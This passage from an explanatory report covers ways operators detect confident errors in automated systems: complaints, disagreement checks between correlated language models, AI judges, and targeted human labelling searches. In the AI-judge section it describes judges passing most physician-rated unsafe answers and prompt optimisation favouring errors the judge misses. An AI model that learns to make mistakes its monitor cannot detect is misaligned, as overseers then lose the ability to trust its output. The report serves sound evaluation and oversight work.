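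Many automated decisions have no later outcome that shows whether they were right. A disputed card payment eventually exposes a missed fraud, but nothing similar happens when software clears an abusive post. In world B of the invented system, a stocktake might reveal, perhaps a year later, that the branch's purchases were in the wrong account.

### Complaints and appeals

For a complaint to reach the operator, someone has to notice the error and think it worth reporting. A cardholder will probably call at once if the system blocks a genuine payment, but may not notice a thief's payment on their statement. On a social network, someone can appeal if software wrongly removes their post, but the author of a harmful post that the software cleared has no reason to. Other users may report the harmful post, unless everyone who sees it approves of it. A woman whose cancer the system missed can't complain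 until she has symptoms.

The number of complaints is therefore a poor guide to the number of errors. If 30% of the 400 confident errors in world A lead to a complaint, and only 5% of the 2,400 in world B do, both worlds produce 120 complaints a month. World B's rate could easily be lower than world A's, because the staff of the branch that resells stationery may never check which account their purchases ended up in.

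Appeals give a poor estimate of the error rate for the same reason as the staff escalations described earlier. Authors who know they broke a rule are less likely to appeal, so reviewers probably overturn a larger share of the appealed removals than they would of all removals.

Some customer-service systems count a conversation as successful when the customer doesn't ask for more help. The documentation for Fin, Intercom's customer-service AI agent, has described two kinds of resolved conversation. In one, the customer confirms that the answer helped. In the other, an "assumed" resolution, the customer leaves without asking for more help. Intercom has also charged businesses for each resolution. A customer who leaves may have the right answer, but may also have given up or believed a wrong one.

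Suppose that in 10,000 conversations, 1,500 customers confirm that the answer helped, 3,500 ask for a person and 5,000 leave without replying. The reported resolution rate is 65% in each row of this table.

| Share of silent customers who got a bad answer | Reported resolution rate | Actual resolution rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 65% |
| 20% | 65% | 55% |
| 50% | 65% | 40% |

If the operator then trains the system on conversations marked as resolved, it treats a customer's silence as a sign that the answer was correct. Card companies do something similar when they record undisputed payments as genuine. A convincing wrong answer is especially likely to end a conversation without complaint, so the training data would include the mistakes customers are worst at noticing, labelled as correct.

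Complaints are more useful as leads than as a measurement. The person complaining often has information that the model lacks, such as why the branch buys stationery. If a branch manager complained about one purchase, the operator could check 20 of the branch's other purchases in an hour and would find about 16 errors. A random audit would have to cover about 530 cases to find that many.

### Disagreement between models

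An operator can also have a second model answer the automated cases and send people the ones where the two models disagree. Suppose a second model disagrees on 4,800 of world B's 80,000 automated cases, including 1,600 of the 2,400 errors. Reviewers would need 240 hours and would find errors in a third of the cases, more than twice the rate in the ordinary queue. But the branch's 800 errors would never reach a person, because this second model, like the language-model labeller described earlier, makes the same errors.

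The check is less useful the more often the two models make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another, and found that they often chose the same wrong answer. If two models guessed independently among the three wrong options of a four-option question, they would match a third of the time. Two related Llama models on the second leaderboard matched on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no known connection, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions and gave the same answer on 99.87% of those.

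More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so if an operator upgrades both models, disagreements may fall faster than errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* covers models that are now old, but newer results are similar. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

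These figures are bad for voting but better for disagreement checks. The best model was wrong on 9.5% of questions, and every model was wrong on only 1.6%. So some other model was right on about five-sixths of the best model's errors. An operator who sent people every question on which the 15 models disagreed would catch those errors. But weak models would also disagree with many correct answers, which would lengthen the queue.

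The 87% also leaves out how often two models are wrong on the same question. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that includes this. Each model answers a question several times, and the measure compares every answer from one model with every answer from the other:

$$\frac{\text{pairs where both answers are wrong and the same}}{\text{pairs where at least one answer is wrong}}$$

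Suppose two models each answer the same 1,000 questions once and each gets 100 wrong. Both are wrong on 20 questions, and they give the same wrong answer on 18 of those. The measure above is only 18/180, or 10%, and a disagreement check would miss just 18 of the first model's 100 errors, even though the models match on 90% of the questions that both got wrong.

This difference helps explain why the earlier evidence on shared errors looked mixed. The low figure for Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-14B included the questions Llama got right. An operator choosing a second model needs to know what share of the first model's errors the second repeats. Measuring this requires a labelled sample that includes automated cases.

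### AI judges

An AI judge is a model that grades another system's output against written criteria. Operators use judges when there is no single correct answer to compare the output with, as with medical advice or a summary of a doctor's appointment. The judge passes most outputs and refers the doubtful ones to people, so it chooses which cases they see.

Abou Mrad and colleagues evaluated AI answers to questions about children's health. AI judges agreed with physicians when rating safety on a scale, but when asked to pass or fail each answer, they passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers were unsafe, a judge passed 89% of those, and physicians saw only the answers it failed. They would see only five or six of the unsafe answers. An operator who counted only what the physicians found would estimate that about 0.5% of answers were unsafe,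 when the true share was 5%.

Panels of several models agreed with physicians no more closely than the best single judge did, and the judges agreed with one another more than with the physicians. As Abou Mrad and colleagues point out, sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge or a clinician works only if the first judge identifies the cases it may have got wrong.

Omissions are especially hard for judges to detect. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test of eight judge designs on clinical notes from which researchers had removed a fact, such as an instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returned. The judges could tell a complete note from an incomplete one only slightly better than chance, although they were good at spotting added or altered facts. Telling them to check for completeness didn't help much, but requiring them to check each fact in the transcript against the note helped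 somewhat.

The number of cases a judge refers can also depend heavily on its instructions. In an audit of three commercial note-writing systems, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79%. A manager who saw only the count of confirmed errors might think the notes contained eight times as many errors as before.

The risk grows when a team uses a judge to improve the system. If the team tries many prompts and keeps the one with the highest score, it favours prompts whose errors the judge misses. In one study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, a new prompt cut dangerous overconfidence by 24.7 points according to one judge, but by 13.1 points according to a judge from a different model family. Correct diagnoses fell by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

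They recommend that clinicians review a random sample of the outputs the judge passed, including ones where several judges agreed. Without such a sample, a fall in referrals could mean either that the outputs are improving or that the system has learned to make mistakes its judge can't detect.

### Paying people to find errors

People can also look for confident errors directly. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (Maurer and Bennette, 2018) describes "Beat the Machine", a game that Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost created for this purpose in 2015. Players submitted web pages that they thought would fool a hate speech classifier. They earned money when the classifier was wrong, and more when it was highly confident or the page was unlike those already found.

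A game like this can find errors that no check of the log would reveal, because players can submit kinds of page that the system hasn't received yet. They can also use their own knowledge of the subject, such as slang that wasn't in the model's training data. But they find only the weaknesses they think of, and some of those may never matter in practice. The rewards also need careful design, because if every error earned the same reward, players could submit a hundred versions of one trick.

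### Searching group by group

The game leaves the whole search to people. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, had software choose the cases and asked people only to label them. (Lakkaraju also led the bail study described earlier.) Their method assumes that confident errors cluster in certain kinds of case and that recorded facts can distinguish those kinds. It needs only the model's answers and scores, so it works on a model that the operator bought from another company. The steps are:

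1. Choose an answer that would be costly if wrong, and collect all the cases to which the model gave that answer with high confidence.
2. List simple descriptions that fit many of these cases, such as "contains this word and not that one".
3. Choose descriptions that together cover every case. The software favours short ones whose cases have similar features and similar scores. Each description defines a group.
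4. Have a person label one random case from each group.
5. Choose the most promising group, label another random case from it and update the results. Repeat until the budget runs out.

In step 5 the software picks the group $i$ with the highest value of

$$\bar{u}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{N_i}}$$

where $\bar{u}_i$ is the average reward from the group so far, $N_i$ is the number of labels from it and $N$ is the total number of labels. A label earns a reward of 1 if it reveals an error, minus a charge for the labelling effort. The first term favours groups where people have already found errors. The second favours groups with few labels, so the software keeps returning to groups it knows little about.

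Finding an error also removes it from the group, so the group becomes less promising as the search continues. The software therefore gives older labels less weight. If a group had 40 unlabelled cases after an early label and has 20 now, the early label counts half as much as a new one.

The researchers tested this on film reviews, sentences from film websites, Amazon reviews, and pictures of cats and dogs. They created most of the blind spots themselves. They trained the picture model only on black dogs and on cats of other colours, so it confidently labelled white dogs as cats. The search used labels for 20% of the confident cases in each set. Errors were more concentrated in its groups than in random groups of the same sizes, with entropy (a measure of how evenly errors are spread) 32% to 37% lower.

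The search method also had the lowest regret of the methods compared for choosing among the groups on three of the four sets. On the Amazon reviews, where the blind spots came from training on electronics and testing on books, another method did slightly better. On the pictures, the full method beat random sampling, labelling the cases the model was least confident about, and labelling the cases least like the training data. It visited groups of white and brown dogs often and a group of white cats much less, because the model had seen white cats in training.

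These tests suited the method, which assumes that errors are clustered, because removing a kind of case from the training data tends to produce such errors. The labelling budget was also large. Labelling 20% of the invented system's automated cases would take 16,000 reviews a month, nearly as many as the whole queue.

A much smaller search could find the problem in world B if the log shows which branch made each purchase, even though the model doesn't use that information. Suppose the software groups the 27,000 stationery purchases by the company's 20 branches and people label 400 of the purchases, which takes 20 hours. By the formula above, nearly half of the labels would go to the branch that resells stationery, and they would reveal about 150 errors. A random sample of 400 purchases would reveal about 12.

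### Rewarding coverage and overconfidence

Lakkaraju and colleagues' method pays the same reward for the hundredth error of one kind as for the first of another. Maurer and Bennette describe an alternative that Bansal and Weld proposed in 2018, which rewards a set of errors for how much of the data it represents:

$$\sum_{x} c_x \cdot \max_{q}\,\text{similarity}(x, q)$$

The sum runs over all the cases in the search, $c_x$ is the model's confidence on case $x$, and $q$ is any error found so far. A case adds more to the sum the more similar it is to the nearest known error. Once the search has found one white dog, finding a second adds almost nothing to the sum, so the software searches elsewhere.

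Maurer and Bennette found a flaw in this reward. It depends on the model's confidence in the cases near an error, and the model may have had low confidence in the error itself. Low-confidence errors are easy to find, so a search can score well by collecting many of them. They ran 1,000 trials on each of the same four data sets, with 1,000 cases and 100 labels per trial. Labelling the cases where the model was least confident earned a higher coverage reward than the search that Bansal and Weld designed to maximise it.

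They also objected to counting every error above a threshold as a discovery. The earlier studies usually set the threshold at 0.65. A perfectly calibrated model is wrong on 35% of cases with that score, so finding errors there may only confirm that its scores are accurate. An operator needs to find overconfidence, the amount by which a model's confidence exceeds its accuracy.

Maurer and Bennette's method gives a reward of $\ln\frac{1}{1-c}$ for finding an error with confidence $c$. The reward is about 1.05 at a confidence of 0.65 and about 3.5 at 0.97. The method then subtracts the average distance from each case to the nearest known error, which favors spreading the search out. After each label, a simple statistical model re-estimates the chance that each remaining case is wrong. They report that this search found overconfident errors more effectively than the earlier methods on the four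 data sets.

The branch's purchases in world B are a serious problem by this measure, because people would find far more errors there than the 3% expected from scores of 0.97. A group with only 3% errors would need no action, even though a search that counted errors alone would report each error as a discovery.

Once a search has found a weak spot, the operator can send that kind of case to people or add examples of it to the training data. Lippmann and colleagues added examples, some aimed at weaknesses that no search had found yet. Examples written by a language model cut confident errors by 22% on average, compared with 16% for examples written by people, and cost less than a tenth as much.

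### Why search results don't give an error rate

In the search by branch, about 38% of the 400 labelled purchases would be wrong, compared with 3% of all 27,000. The rates differ because the software labels purchases from the worst group far more often than purchases from the others.

With Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, an analyst could partly correct this by calculating a rate for each group and weighting it by the group's size, because the software chooses at random within groups. But the estimate would tend to be too low, because the software tends to neglect a group whose first few labels show no errors. The greedy rule described earlier has the same problem more severely. The correction isn't possible with Maurer and Bennette's method, which always labels the single case with the highest expected reward, so the other cases have no chance of selection at that step.

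A targeted search that finds no errors is also hard to interpret. If a random audit of 400 automated cases finds no errors, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 0.75%. A targeted search of 400 cases with the same result sets no such limit, because the errors may be in a kind of case that the search did not cover.
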